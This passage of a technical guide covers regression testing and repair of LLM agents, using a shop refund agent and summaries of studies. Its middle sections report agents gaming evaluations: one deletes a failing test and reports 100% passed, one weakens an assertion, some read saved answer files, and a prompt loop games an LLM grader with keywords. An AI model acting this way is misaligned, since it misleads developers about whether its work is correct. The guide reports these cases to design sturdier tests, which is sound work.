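| Variant in wording | The customer wants "my £40 back" and doesn't mention a lost parcel | 45 | 10 | No refund, no credit |
| Variant in data | The lamp was out of stock, so its only parcel left late | 40 | 5 | No refund, no credit |
| Variant in tools | The refund tool returns an error, but the credit tool works | 45 | 10 | No refund, no credit |
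| Variant in route | The customer asks where the parcel is and wants a refund only several messages later | 31 | 30 | No refund, no credit |
| Preservation | An ordinary order on the last day of the limit | 30 | 30 | Refunds equal the price, no credit |
| Preservation | An ordinary order one day too late | 31 | 31 | No refund, no credit |
| Held-out | A customer writing in Spanish wants credit for a pre-ordered lamp | 70 | 3 | No refund, no credit |
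| Held-out | The same request for a more recent purchase | 28 | 3 | Credit equals the price, no refund |

The reproduction has to fail before the fix, or it hasn't reproduced the problem. The variants should fail too. If the unfixed agent handles a variant correctly, that variant can't show that the fix worked, however closely it resembles the incident.

Each variant can expose a different symptom fix. The prompt rule against refunding reshipped orders fails on the wording variant, where the customer doesn't mention the lost parcel. The tool variant tests whether an agent that can't pay money issues credit instead. In the route variant, the agent has to decide from a lookup it made much earlier in the conversation.

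The two preservation cases come from an order with $b = 31$ and $s = 30$, which only just meets the failure condition. In one, the customer bought it a day later, so the refund is valid. In the other, the shop sent it a day earlier, so even the unfixed agent rightly refuses. An agent told to allow refunds for only nine days instead of 30 will pass the reproduction and three of the four variants, but it will refuse a valid refund on the last day of the 30-day limit.

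A colleague should write the held-out cases from the shop's policy and keep them from whoever makes the fix, whether a person or a model. Changing several things at once in a case helps, as in the Spanish request for credit on a pre-order. At least one held-out case should require a payment, because an agent that never paid anyone would pass all the others. If the agent fails a held-out case and the developer uses that case to improve the fix, the case is no longer held out, and the colleague has to write a new one.

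### Tests that pass whether or not the bug is there

A test is discriminating if its result depends on whether the cause is present. For an agent whose runs vary, we can measure this by comparing two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{cause removed})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{cause present})}.$$

If a repaired agent passes a test case in 99% of runs and the unfixed agent passes it in 95%, the ratio of their pass rates is 1.04, and a pass is almost no evidence of a repair. If the unfixed agent passes in only 5% of runs, the ratio is about 20, and a pass is much stronger evidence. Preservation cases test for regressions, so their ratio is near 1 by design, and a pass on one is almost no evidence that the fix worked.

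*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measures how often coding agents rely on tests that pass whether or not the bug is fixed. In their example, an agent has to fix how a program formats dates for different countries. It edits the code and tests that the output is text. The test passes, but it would also have passed on the buggy code, which returned text too.

Xu and Wu gave 110 real bugs to an agent running GPT-5.6-sol and recorded every test it chose to run after its first edit. They replayed each test on the original buggy code and on the developers' fix. They copied over only the test and its supporting files, and set aside tests that needed something from the agent's patch, because those would fail on the buggy code for a trivial reason. The table covers the 2,548 tests that passed on the agent's patch and gave a usable result in both replays.

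| On the buggy code | On the developers' fix | What the pass on the agent's patch shows | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The patch changed the faulty behaviour as the developers did | 1,007 |
| Fails | Fails | The patch changed something, but the test would reject the developers' fix | 370 |
| Passes | Passes | The patch kept some behaviour that already worked | 1,141 |
| Passes | Fails | The patch kept behaviour that the developers' fix changed | 30 |

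The last two rows make up 46.0% of the tests. Most runs also contained at least one discriminating test, but 23.8% of the runs in which the agent received no feedback ended with a patch and passing tests that would all have passed on the buggy code too. Those patches weren't necessarily wrong. The kinds of evidence the agent had collected in a run predicted only moderately well whether its patch was right.

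The researchers then tried telling the agent about the replays. In some runs, after each passing test, the agent saw that test's result on the buggy code. In others, it saw only a reminder that a passing test may not cover the reported bug. The share of runs that ended without discriminating evidence was 23.8% with no message, 21.4% with the reminder and 13.6% with the replay result. The share of bugs fixed barely changed, at 65.9%, 66.0% and 66.8% respectively. With a second model, GPT-5.6-terra, the replay result had no measurable benefit over the reminder, though that experiment covered only 20 bugs. The replay therefore seems more useful for helping developers decide whether to trust a fix than for improving the fixes.

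The developer of an agent can do the same replay by keeping the old version of the harness. There is no developers' fix to compare with, but the counterfactual rerun that identified the cause can be used instead. In the shop example, this is the rerun with the purchase date added to the lookup result by hand. The comparison also reveals tests that are too specific. For example, a test that requires the agent's reply to mention the purchase date would fail before the fix and pass after it, but it would also reject an agent that refuses correctly without mentioning the date.

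### New tests from wrong versions of a right fix

Replaying shows which existing tests discriminate, but not which tests are missing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, look for the missing ones with a system called STING, which starts from a correct patch:

1. STING makes slightly wrong versions of the patch. It applies 32 fixed kinds of change, such as reversing a condition or moving a boundary, and a language model proposes further changes.
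2. It runs the existing tests on every version and keeps those that pass them all. Each survivor points to behaviour that the tests don't check.
3. A language model compares each survivor with the correct patch and writes tests for the difference.
4. STING admits a new test only if it passes on the correct patch, fails on at least one survivor, and still passes after STING rewrites the correct patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables. A language model also screens out tests that depend on one particular implementation.

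For example, to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, the developers changed how one function writes special characters, so they also had to change a second function that reads the result. A coding agent changed only the first function, but its patch passed the existing tests because none of them ran text through both functions. STING produced a wrong version of the second function that also passed those tests, and then a test that runs text through both functions and rejects the agent's patch.

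Li and colleagues applied STING to the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. In 385 of them (77%), at least one wrong version passed all the existing tests. That figure may be too high, because STING's filters may have missed some versions that differ from the correct patch only in form. The evidence of a gap in the existing tests is firmer for the 211 bugs (42%) for which STING produced admitted tests, 1,014 in total.

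They then reran the patches of ten leading coding agents. The new tests rejected between 21 and 45 previously accepted patches per agent, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points and changed their ranking. The researchers inspected 66 of the 329 rejected patches and found only one ambiguous rejection. They also examined 77 of the bugs with survivors to see what the original tests had missed. The table pairs each pattern with an equivalent gap for the shop.

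| Gap in the tests | Bugs | Example from Django | Equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 43 | The test tries one security setting out of several | Every test order has a replacement parcel |
| Only one path through the fix | 15 | The test covers a custom setup but not the default | The tests cover refunds but not store credit |
| Weak requirements | 13 | The test checks a list's contents but not their type | The test checks for a polite refusal but not for payments |
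| Missing surroundings | 6 | The test assumes that no password is already set | No test customer has had an earlier refund |

The shop's developer can use the same method by hand. In the correct fix, the lookup tool returns the purchase date and both payment tools check it. In one wrong version, the lookup tool returns the date of the first shipment and labels it as the purchase date. This version passes the four cases used earlier to compare fixes, if the first parcels left soon after the sale. It fails on the out-of-stock lamp, whose first parcel left 35 days after the purchase. In another wrong version, the payment tools start refusing refunds on day 30 instead of day 31. This version also passes the four earlier cases and fails only on the order on the last day of the limit.

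STING's last condition also applies here. A new case should pass whether the developer puts the date check in one shared function or in each tool, since customers get the same result either way.

### Fixes fitted to the visible tests

If the person or program making a fix can see the tests, the fix may overfit, meaning that it works for those tests and little else. Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, looked for overfitting in fixes for 449 Python bugs, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. One program wrote the patches and another wrote a visible test for each bug, while the project developers' tests stayed hidden. Of the 229 Claude patches that passed the visible test, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden ones, as did 58 of 176 (33.0%) for GPT-4o. Because the two programs worked separately, these failures are mainly evidence of weak visible tests rather than overfitting.

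The next step gives better evidence of overfitting. When a patch failed the visible test, the model received the test and its output and could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. This produced 22 more passes for each model, but more than half of those patches failed the hidden tests. Overall, the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o. In one case, the revised patch called the same text-replacement function three times just to produce the quotation marks that the test expected. Some of the increase probably occurred because the bugs that needed revision were harder to begin with.

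Hiding the visible test from the model didn't solve the problem. When Claude learned only that its patch had not yet passed, 8 of the 14 revised patches that eventually passed still failed the hidden tests. Better tests helped more. In a separate experiment where the models could see the developers' own tests for the reported bug, only 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed the remaining hidden tests.

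We can learn little about today's agents from these percentages, because both models are old and the task was to write Python patches. But whatever is being edited, a process that keeps every edit that raises a score will also keep edits that exploit gaps in what the score measures. The trained models that improved on one prompt injection benchmark but not on two others had the same problem.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) ran automated loops that rewrote the prompts of agents for reviewing contracts and similar work, with a language model grading part of the results. One loop told the agent to open every explanation with certain technical terms that raised the grader's scores. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding problems in contracts. In another set of runs, agents found saved files containing the expected answers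 and passed all 47 cases. Without access to those files, the same agent passed 68.1%.

Wahi noticed the copied answers because of a mistake in the test set. One case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. An agent that honestly read the contract would not report this, so a perfect score meant that the agent had seen the answers. Wahi now deliberately includes one such impossible case in each set.

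To detect overfitting, Wahi splits the cases into visible and held-out ones once, before any edits. The models that write the edits receive only the visible cases and no information about which held-out cases failed. In the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain is only two cases, though Wahi considers the result good evidence that the improvement was general. For sets of fewer than 20 cases, Wahi holds none out, because a single case would change the score too much.

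A few held-out cases can still be useful after a single incident, though that policy is sensible for estimating a pass rate. If the repaired shop agent still pays for the pre-ordered lamp from 70 days ago, that failure alone shows that the fix is incomplete. Passing both held-out cases is much weaker evidence that the fix is complete.

A developer can also read an edit for signs of overfitting. Wahi asks whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. A 30-day limit from the shop's policy would still be correct, but a nine-day limit chosen because it gives the right answer for the lamp would not.

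### Loops that weaken or delete tests

A program that can edit the tests can make them pass even more easily. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) studied a system of LLM agents that wrote tests for the screens of a business application and repaired them when they failed. In seven of the ten groups of tests it worked on, every remaining test passed by the end.

In one of the seven, the system changed a test that required a value to equal 5 so that it accepted anything other than zero or empty. In another, it couldn't get a test to pass, so on the seventh retry it deleted the test and reported that 100% had passed. Counting these two groups as failures lowers the success rate from 70% to 50%. One system with ten groups of tests is too small a sample to show how common such changes are. The system was also supposed to edit tests, which makes this kind of mistake easier.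 In the shop, the equivalent would be to replace "no refund, no credit" with "the agent sent a reply".

Lee recommends that a person approve any change that alters what a test requires or reduces the number of tests. A program can flag both kinds of change by comparing the old and new test files. When the fault is in the agent rather than the tests, the simplest protection is to prevent whoever makes the fix from editing the tests, as HarnessFix does.

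Wahi separates diagnosing, editing and grading. One model reads the failed cases and explains them but isn't allowed to write the fix, because a model that does both can invent a diagnosis to justify an edit it has already chosen. A second model drafts the edit but can't run or apply it. The draft then goes through simple automatic checks, for example that the output format is unchanged. A third model reviews the draft but can't change it or overrule the checks. A coordinating agent applies the edit, runs the tests and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

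In about 50 rounds of editing, these checks and tests stopped or reversed 13 edits. The reviewing model had approved six of them, but they lowered the pass rate when the coordinating agent ran the tests, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, so reviewing the text of a fix evidently can't replace running it.

Separating the roles doesn't help if the tests are poor. In *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote a test from the bug report and a second agent fixed the code. The test had to fail on the buggy code. The second agent couldn't change the test, but it could revise its patch up to five times in response to the result. The table shows how the success of the same fixing agent, built on a small Qwen model, varied with the source of the tests. The middle column gives the share of tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix.

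| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| The Qwen model after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The project's developers | – | 69.4% |

The fixing agent did worse with bad tests than with no tests, because it revised good patches to satisfy wrong requirements. The experiment shows that a test can fail on the buggy code and still be wrong. It varied who wrote the tests but always kept the writer and the fixer separate, so it can't show how much the separation contributed.

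Tao and colleagues also found that one test often isn't enough. When separate GPT-5.6-sol agents wrote the tests and fixed the code, the tests raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, they raised it only from 61.6% to 62.3%, whereas the developers' tests raised it to 73.4%. One likely reason is that a typical bug in SWE-bench Pro comes with three tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified, and each generated test covered only one aspect of the bug.

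### Checking the records or asking a model

A program should grade any behaviour that leaves a record. The shop's rule concerns money and credit, and the database shows whether either has moved. The agent's wording can't affect that check, and the same record always gets the same grade.

Language models are less reliable graders of such facts. Wahi had one rate code quality on a scale of 1 to 5. The model gave a service 4 for robustness, but a human expert gave it 1 because the service never released memory and would eventually crash. Four rewrites of the grader's instructions didn't bring its scores closer to the reference scores. Making the grader write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. However, a model had produced most of the reference scores.

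Checks in code can be wrong too. In one of Wahi's early experiments, an edit deleted all the scoring instructions from a grader's prompt, and the grader then produced text that the program couldn't read. The program silently recorded a score of 3 each time. Since 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the broken prompt. A program that can't read a result should report an error instead of filling in a value. A check can also be too strict. If the shop's test required exactly one refund, it would fail an agent that correctly refunded the price in two payments, so the test checks the total refunded.

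Some faults don't appear in the records, such as the false promise mentioned earlier, in which the agent announces a refund that the payment tool then blocks. The wording of such promises varies too much for a list of forbidden phrases to catch them, so a model is a reasonable grader. It should receive the policy, the final records and the reply, and answer a narrow question, such as whether the agent promised a payment that isn't in the records.

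The developer should first test the grader on replies that people have already judged, including some false promises. The grader should also be allowed to change a pass to a failure but not the reverse, so that if the records show a wrongful refund, the agent still fails however it explains the refund.

### When the tests share the developer's mistake

The developer derives the variants from a theory of the cause. If the theory is wrong, the variants may be wrong in the same way, and the fix will pass them all. This is a serious problem, and a discriminating test doesn't solve it.

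Suppose the shop's developer notices that the original order had two shipments and concludes that the lookup tool should return the first shipment's date. The developer writes ten variants with different customers, products and reasons for a second parcel. All ten fail before the fix and pass after it, and so do ten held-out cases from a colleague who has heard the same explanation. But the agent still wrongly refunds the lamp that was out of stock, because the shop sent it only once.

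A language model that writes both a fix and its tests can make similar mistakes in both. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three models write fixes and tests for 832 known bugs. They warn that a generated test can match the model's wrong patch but conflict with the developers' fix, which makes both the patch and the test look correct. Of the 185 errors they examined by hand in the generated tests, 46 came from leaving out a condition needed to trigger the bug. Having separate agents write the fix and the test only partly solves this, since Tao and colleagues acknowledge that both agents can misread a bug report in the same way.

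The danger is smaller if the expected results come from the policy and not from the diagnosis. The shop's sales records contain the purchase dates, so the right result for each order doesn't depend on why the agent failed. A wrong diagnosis can still lead the developer to choose the wrong cases, but not to expect the wrong results. Wahi describes a test whose expected result was wrong because a data error had marked a contract without its required tax clauses as acceptable. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the test counted this as a mistake, and the automated loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

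The developer can also test the theory before making a fix, by running the unfixed agent on cases that should be safe if the theory is right. If second shipments were the cause, the unfixed agent should handle every single-shipment order correctly. But it pays for the out-of-stock lamp in a single-shipment order, so the theory is wrong or incomplete. Similarly, if a preservation case fails on the unfixed agent, the developer has misjudged which cases the cause affects.

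This works only if somebody thinks of an order like the out-of-stock lamp. Real requests can include cases that nobody thought of. The shop could pick past requests at random, have staff who don't know the diagnosis decide each one from the policy, and run the agent on them in a copy of the database. But random sampling finds rare faults slowly. If the remaining fault affects 2% of requests, a sample of 100 will miss it with probability $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. The shop can improve its chances by sampling more heavily from unusual orders, such as those with several parcels, changed addresses or long gaps between any two recorded dates.

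## How can an agent be regression-tested when its runs differ?

A regression test for ordinary software usually needs only one run, but an agent that passes a test once may fail it the next time. A failure after a change may therefore have nothing to do with the change. The developer has to estimate how often the agent succeeds before and after the change and judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, which can take hundreds of runs. Recorded runs and tests of single components reduce the number of runs needed, but they can't show how the model will respond to something new.

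### How many runs are needed

The 95% upper limit on the failure rate, by the formula given earlier, is 26% after 10 independent runs without a failure, about 5% after 60 and about 1% after 300.

The limit applies only to the situations in those runs. If the shop's agent handles the lamp request correctly 300 times, the developer knows that it rarely refunds that lamp, but nothing about how it handles pre-orders. Running 30 different cases ten times each tests more situations with the same number of runs. If all 300 runs pass, the average failure rate across the 30 cases is below about 1%, but one of the cases could still fail a quarter of the time.

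Comparing two versions takes more runs because both success rates are uncertain. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the success rates before and after the change, and $\bar p$ their average. The number of runs needed for each version is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}.$$

The factor 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, which checks for changes in either direction. The factor 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the assumed size.

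| Fall in the success rate | Runs needed for each version |
|---|---|
| From 90% to 80% | about 199 |
| From 90% to 85% | about 686 |
| From 90% to 87% | about 1,770 |

A developer who already knows the old version's success rate needs fewer runs. If that rate is exactly 90%, a test that looks only for a decline needs about 100 runs of the new version for a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which proposes a method for testing agents, also gives about 100 runs for a ten-point drop. It calculates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex run costs $5 to $15. The 7,605 runs in the paper's own experiments cost only $227 in total, so the cost depends heavily on the agent.

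A sequential test can stop early when the results are clear. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent's success rate is still 90% or has fallen to 80%. The test tracks a ratio that starts at 1. Each failure doubles the ratio, because a failure is twice as likely at a success rate of 80% as at 90%, and each success multiplies it by 0.8/0.9. The developer rejects the new version if the ratio reaches 16 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 0.21. These limits keep the chance of wrongly rejecting a good version to about 5% and of wrongly accepting a bad one to about 20%. The test can end after four runs if they all fail, or after 14 if they all succeed.

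With these settings, the sequential test takes roughly 40 runs on average, compared with 69 for an equally reliable test of fixed length. Bhardwaj reports a larger saving, 78%, in his own experiments. He also adds a third verdict, inconclusive, for when the evidence supports neither a pass nor a fail. Without it, a developer who has run out of money for more runs would have to call a doubtful result one or the other.

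Large test sets create another problem. If 100 independent tests each fail 5% of the time by chance, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

An unchanged agent would fail five of the tests on average. A developer who blocks every release with a failed test would almost never release anything, and one who gets used to ignoring failures will also ignore failures caused by real regressions.

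Rerunning failed tests reduces false alarms but also hides some regressions. If a test counts as failed only when it fails twice in a row, the chance of at least one false alarm among the 100 tests falls from 99.4% to about 22%. But a test that has started to fail in half of its runs will then pass three times out of four. It is better to give each suspicious test a larger, fixed number of new runs, and to require stronger evidence of a regression in each one when there are many.

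### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Some cases are harder than others, so comparing two versions on different cases mixes the effect of the change with differences in difficulty. A paired comparison runs both versions on the same cases, with the same starting data.

Suppose the old and new versions each attempt the same 100 cases once, and the old version passes 90 while the new one passes 82. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the cases that one version passes and the other fails. Say nine cases went from pass to fail and one went from fail to pass. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. If 14 cases got worse and six got better, the scores would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so it would be much weaker evidence of a regression.

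Running each version of an agent once can't show which changes in individual cases are real. If an unchanged agent succeeds on every case with probability 0.9, two of its runs will disagree on an average of $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the cases. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much results would vary between runs. The paper therefore repeats part of its experiment to measure this variation. A developer can run each case several times with each version and compare the success rates case by case. Five runs of one case shouldn't count as five separate cases, though, because they depend on the same request.

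An average success rate also hides how reliable the agent is for someone who uses it repeatedly. If $p_i$ is the success rate on case $i$ and there are $N$ cases, the expected share of cases on which the agent succeeds in all $k$ runs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}.$$

Two agents with the same average success rate can need different repairs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every case will succeed in all ten of ten runs on only 35% of cases. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of cases and always fails on the rest will succeed in all ten runs on 90% of cases. The first agent is unreliable everywhere, while the second has one consistent fault.

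The coding agent mentioned at the beginning was closer to the second kind. It solved 34.4% of its tasks on a typical attempt and 15.5% on all five attempts. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, the agent would have solved only 0.5% of them on all five.

### Turning a recorded incident into a test

Replay avoids some of this variation because it reuses results from an earlier run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that current testing frameworks offer limited support for it. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, present a program that turns a recorded failure into a regression test. The replay methods described earlier for diagnosis repeat a run up to a suspicious step and then continue live. Chronicle can also run a single part in the middle live and take the rest from the record. It works as follows:

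1. The developer marks the boundaries of the agent, which are the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next.
2. During a run, Chronicle saves the input and output each time the agent crosses a boundary. It numbers repeated crossings, so the record distinguishes the first model call from the second.
3. The developer chooses which crossings to execute live with new code. This is called cut-point replay. Chronicle returns the recorded output for all the others.
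4. Chronicle counts how often the agent crosses each recorded boundary. If there is an extra call or a missing one, the replay stops with an error, because the record no longer fits the run.
5. An assertion, which is a condition that a program can check, decides whether the test passes. It might require the payment tool to have refused a payment.

In one of Chawla and Koul's incidents, a customer asked for a trade worth about $1,000, and the agent sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The fix was a limit inside the trading tool. The test takes the model's mistaken order from the record and runs the trading tool live. It passes if the limit blocks the order, and fails without the limit because the tool places the order.

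| Incident | What went wrong | Check added to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The amount came from the order number | Maximum amount |
| Invoice | The agent used the wrong currency | Currency check |
| Trade | The agent read a dollar value as a number of shares | Maximum value |
| Email | The message went to too many people | List of permitted recipients |
| Payout | Someone substituted another account | Account check |
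| Deletion | The agent removed a file in use | Approval before deletion |

In all six incidents, the test failed on the old code and passed on both the fixed code and a harmless rewording of it. A simpler method that took every output from the record gave the same verdict for all three versions of the code, because it never ran the changed tool.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the fixes, such as reversing a comparison or changing a number. The cut-point tests detected 51 of them, and the simpler method detected none. Another 110 made no difference to the recorded request, so no test based on that recording could have detected them. The remaining 31 changed details that the assertion ignored, such as a status label. None of the undetected alterations let the recorded harmful action through. But a fix that blocks one recorded trade could still fail on a slightly smaller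 one, so the developer also needs variants like those described in the last section.

The six agents were short and used simulated models, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but doesn't show how well it would work on long runs with a real model. Chronicle also misses a change in the order of calls if their numbers stay the same, and it can't reproduce information that the developer forgot to record, such as the time of day.

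The more basic limit is that the model produced each recorded reply from the old input. In the shop, the developer can replay the agent's recorded decision to refund the lamp and run the payment tool live to see whether its new date check blocks the refund. This tests the check without calling the model, but it doesn't test the other half of the repair, which adds the purchase date to the lookup result. The lookup result didn't include that date when the run was recorded, so the recorded reply will still be to pay. To learn whether the model now refuses, the developer has to run it live from the lookup result onward. If it then asks the customer a question or calls another tool, the record contains no answer, and the test has to continue with live tools and a simulated customer.

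### Testing components, groups of cases and whole runs

Developers of ordinary software run many quick tests of small parts, fewer tests of how the parts work together, and a few tests of the whole system. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to agents. They replace the model with a stand-in that gives prepared replies, then check the agent's recorded steps automatically. Tests of the whole agent come last because they are slow and expensive and don't show which part failed.

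Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, divided the software of an agent that takes food and drink orders into components and wrote separate tests for each. None of the tests calls the model. All 225 tests take a total of 2.39 seconds, while one live conversation with the agent typically takes 73 seconds.

They then disabled one component at a time. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, for five of the seven components.

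| Disabled component | All tests | The component's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting requests outside the agent's scope | −1.7 | −36.4 |
| Escalation rules | −4.6 | −50.0 |
| Blocking suspicious input | −5.0 | −63.2 |
| Splitting a request into smaller goals | −5.9 | −90.9 |
| Matching words to items on the menu | −26.5 | −95.2 |

A developer watching only the overall score could mistake most of these faults for ordinary variation. The faulty component's own tests make the fault obvious, partly because Zhang and colleagues wrote them to check exactly what they later disabled. The results of other components' tests are more informative. They mostly stayed the same, so the developer could tell where the fault was. Matching words to menu items was an exception because many other components depend on it.

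The tests did worse on real faults. When the researchers restored two old bugs from the agent's history, no test result changed. In a third case, the agent had sometimes placed orders without the customer's confirmation. The developers overcorrected, and for a time the agent failed to place the order in about half of the rounds, despite the customer's explicit confirmation. People found the problem by reading conversations. The component responsible had no tests, and Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting such a component as untested instead of as passing.

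They also found that an order placed in one test run was still in the system during the next, which made unrelated tests fail. The shop's tests avoid this because the harness restores the database before each run.

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) kept the model in the test but looked at groups of related cases. They divided the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified into groups of at least five, based on whether the original agent had solved each task and how it had worked, such as how much effort it spent on testing. They then changed the agent's model or prompt.

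| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Newer model from the same company | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The new command format raised the overall score by almost 25 percentage points, but a fifth of the task groups got worse. Some of these declines are probably due to chance. Muse and colleagues count a group as worse if even one more of its tasks fails, and they chose groups in which the original agent had solved nearly all the tasks or nearly none. A group with a perfect record can't improve, so random failures can only make it look worse. A second run of the original agent would very likely have some "worse" groups too, and would show how many to expect without any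 change to the agent.

The groups also help when a developer can't run every task. CASPER runs one to four tasks from each group on the new version, predicts which groups have got worse and puts them first. Its ranking did 7.7% to 49.5% better than a random order on a measure of how early the groups that got worse appear. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several settings for each change. The ranking is a reasonable way to decide what to test first, but the groups at the bottom may still contain regressions.

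Combining these methods makes sense for most agents. The shop could run its component tests and replays after every code edit, and some live cases from each group after every change that affects the model's input. It would run all the live cases before a release.

### Which changes should trigger a rerun

An agent's behaviour can change even when nobody edits its code. Muse and colleagues list changes to the model, prompts, sampling settings, tools and surrounding code as reasons to rerun regression tests. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) also lists major updates to the documents that a system searches. The table applies these reasons to the shop.

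| What changes | Example | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider replaces the model with a newer version | All live cases, because recorded replies came from the old model |
| Prompt | The developer adds a rule about store credit | Live cases that the rule covers, and a wide sample of those it shouldn't affect |
| Tool | The lookup tool starts to return the purchase date | Tests of the tool, replays, and live cases that use the tool |
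| Retrieved data | The shop publishes a new returns policy | Live cases that depend on the policy, after checking their expected results |
| Control code | The harness shortens long conversations differently | Component tests, replays, and live cases with long conversations |

A change to a tool's description should be tested like a change to the prompt. If the model, or a website or other outside service that the agent uses, can change without notice, the developer should also run a small set of live cases on a schedule.

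### When a coding agent makes the change

Many developers now have a coding agent edit their software, including the harnesses of other agents. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured how often coding agents break things that already work. They took 280 series of 20 requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never learned the results.

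Across ten models, the agent broke at least one passing test in 22.9% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 42.8% (Kimi K3) of its attempts at a series of 20 requests. If every request carries the same independent risk, the agent broke something in about 1.3% to 2.8% of requests. Without a regression test, a risk that seems harmless for one request therefore becomes a serious problem over 20.

For nine of the ten models, the most common cause of failed requests was breaking behaviour that the request had nothing to do with, though another model made most of these classifications. The agents' own tests did little to prevent mistakes. On average, the final code passed all the hidden tests in only 51% of attempts. (The paper also reports that 71% of the series succeeded in at least one of eight attempts, but a developer who makes each change once can't rely on that.)

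Having another model review the code wasn't a reliable substitute for tests. Seven of the ten models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

Telling the agent once after each failed request that its work had failed, and giving it one chance to repair the code, raised the share of completed series by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. The repairs also broke other tests, which raised the share of series with a regression by 3 to 9 points. In experiments with two models, one round of feedback that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds without the names. A developer who uses a coding agent to repair another agent should therefore run the regression suite after every edit, including repairs, and tell the coding agent which tests failed, except for held-out cases.

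### Changes that are safe alone but harmful together

Two changes can each pass every test and still cause a failure when both are active. Suppose the shop has repaired its agent so that the refund and store credit tools both reject orders older than 30 days. The developer then adds a prompt rule telling the agent to try another tool when one fails. This is harmless by itself because the store credit tool also rejects the order. Another developer adds a tool that issues discount codes to customers who complain. This is also harmless by itself, because the agent accepts the refund tool's rejection and explains it to the customer. With both changes, the agent may treat the rejection as a tool failure and give the customer a discount code worth the price of the lamp.

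Let $p_0$ be the success rate without either change, $p_A$ and $p_B$ the rates with one of them, and $p_{AB}$ the rate with both. The extra effect of combining them is

$$I = p_{AB} - p_A - p_B + p_0.$$

If $I$ is negative, the combination does worse than the separate results would predict. Measuring $I$ precisely takes four versions, each with about twice as many runs as a two-version comparison needs for an effect of the same size. Ten changes have 1,024 possible combinations, which is too many to test. The practical solution is to test the exact combination that will be released and, if it fails, remove one change at a time.

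Small losses can also add up. A change that lowers the success rate by one percentage point will usually pass a test with 200 runs. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, ten such changes can lower the rate by ten points without any test failing. Comparing each release with a fixed older version as well will reveal the decline.

### Why Claude Code got worse in spring 2026

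In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms the decline and attributes it to three changes to the product, none of which altered the models.

| Change | Released | Withdrawn or fixed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Answers came faster, but users found the agent less intelligent |
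| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | A bug removed it again on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had done things |
| Prompt limits on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell, in combination with other prompt changes |

Anthropic's tests had shown that lower reasoning effort slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. The company decided that this was a good trade, but many users disagreed. More runs wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because Anthropic misjudged how much the loss mattered.

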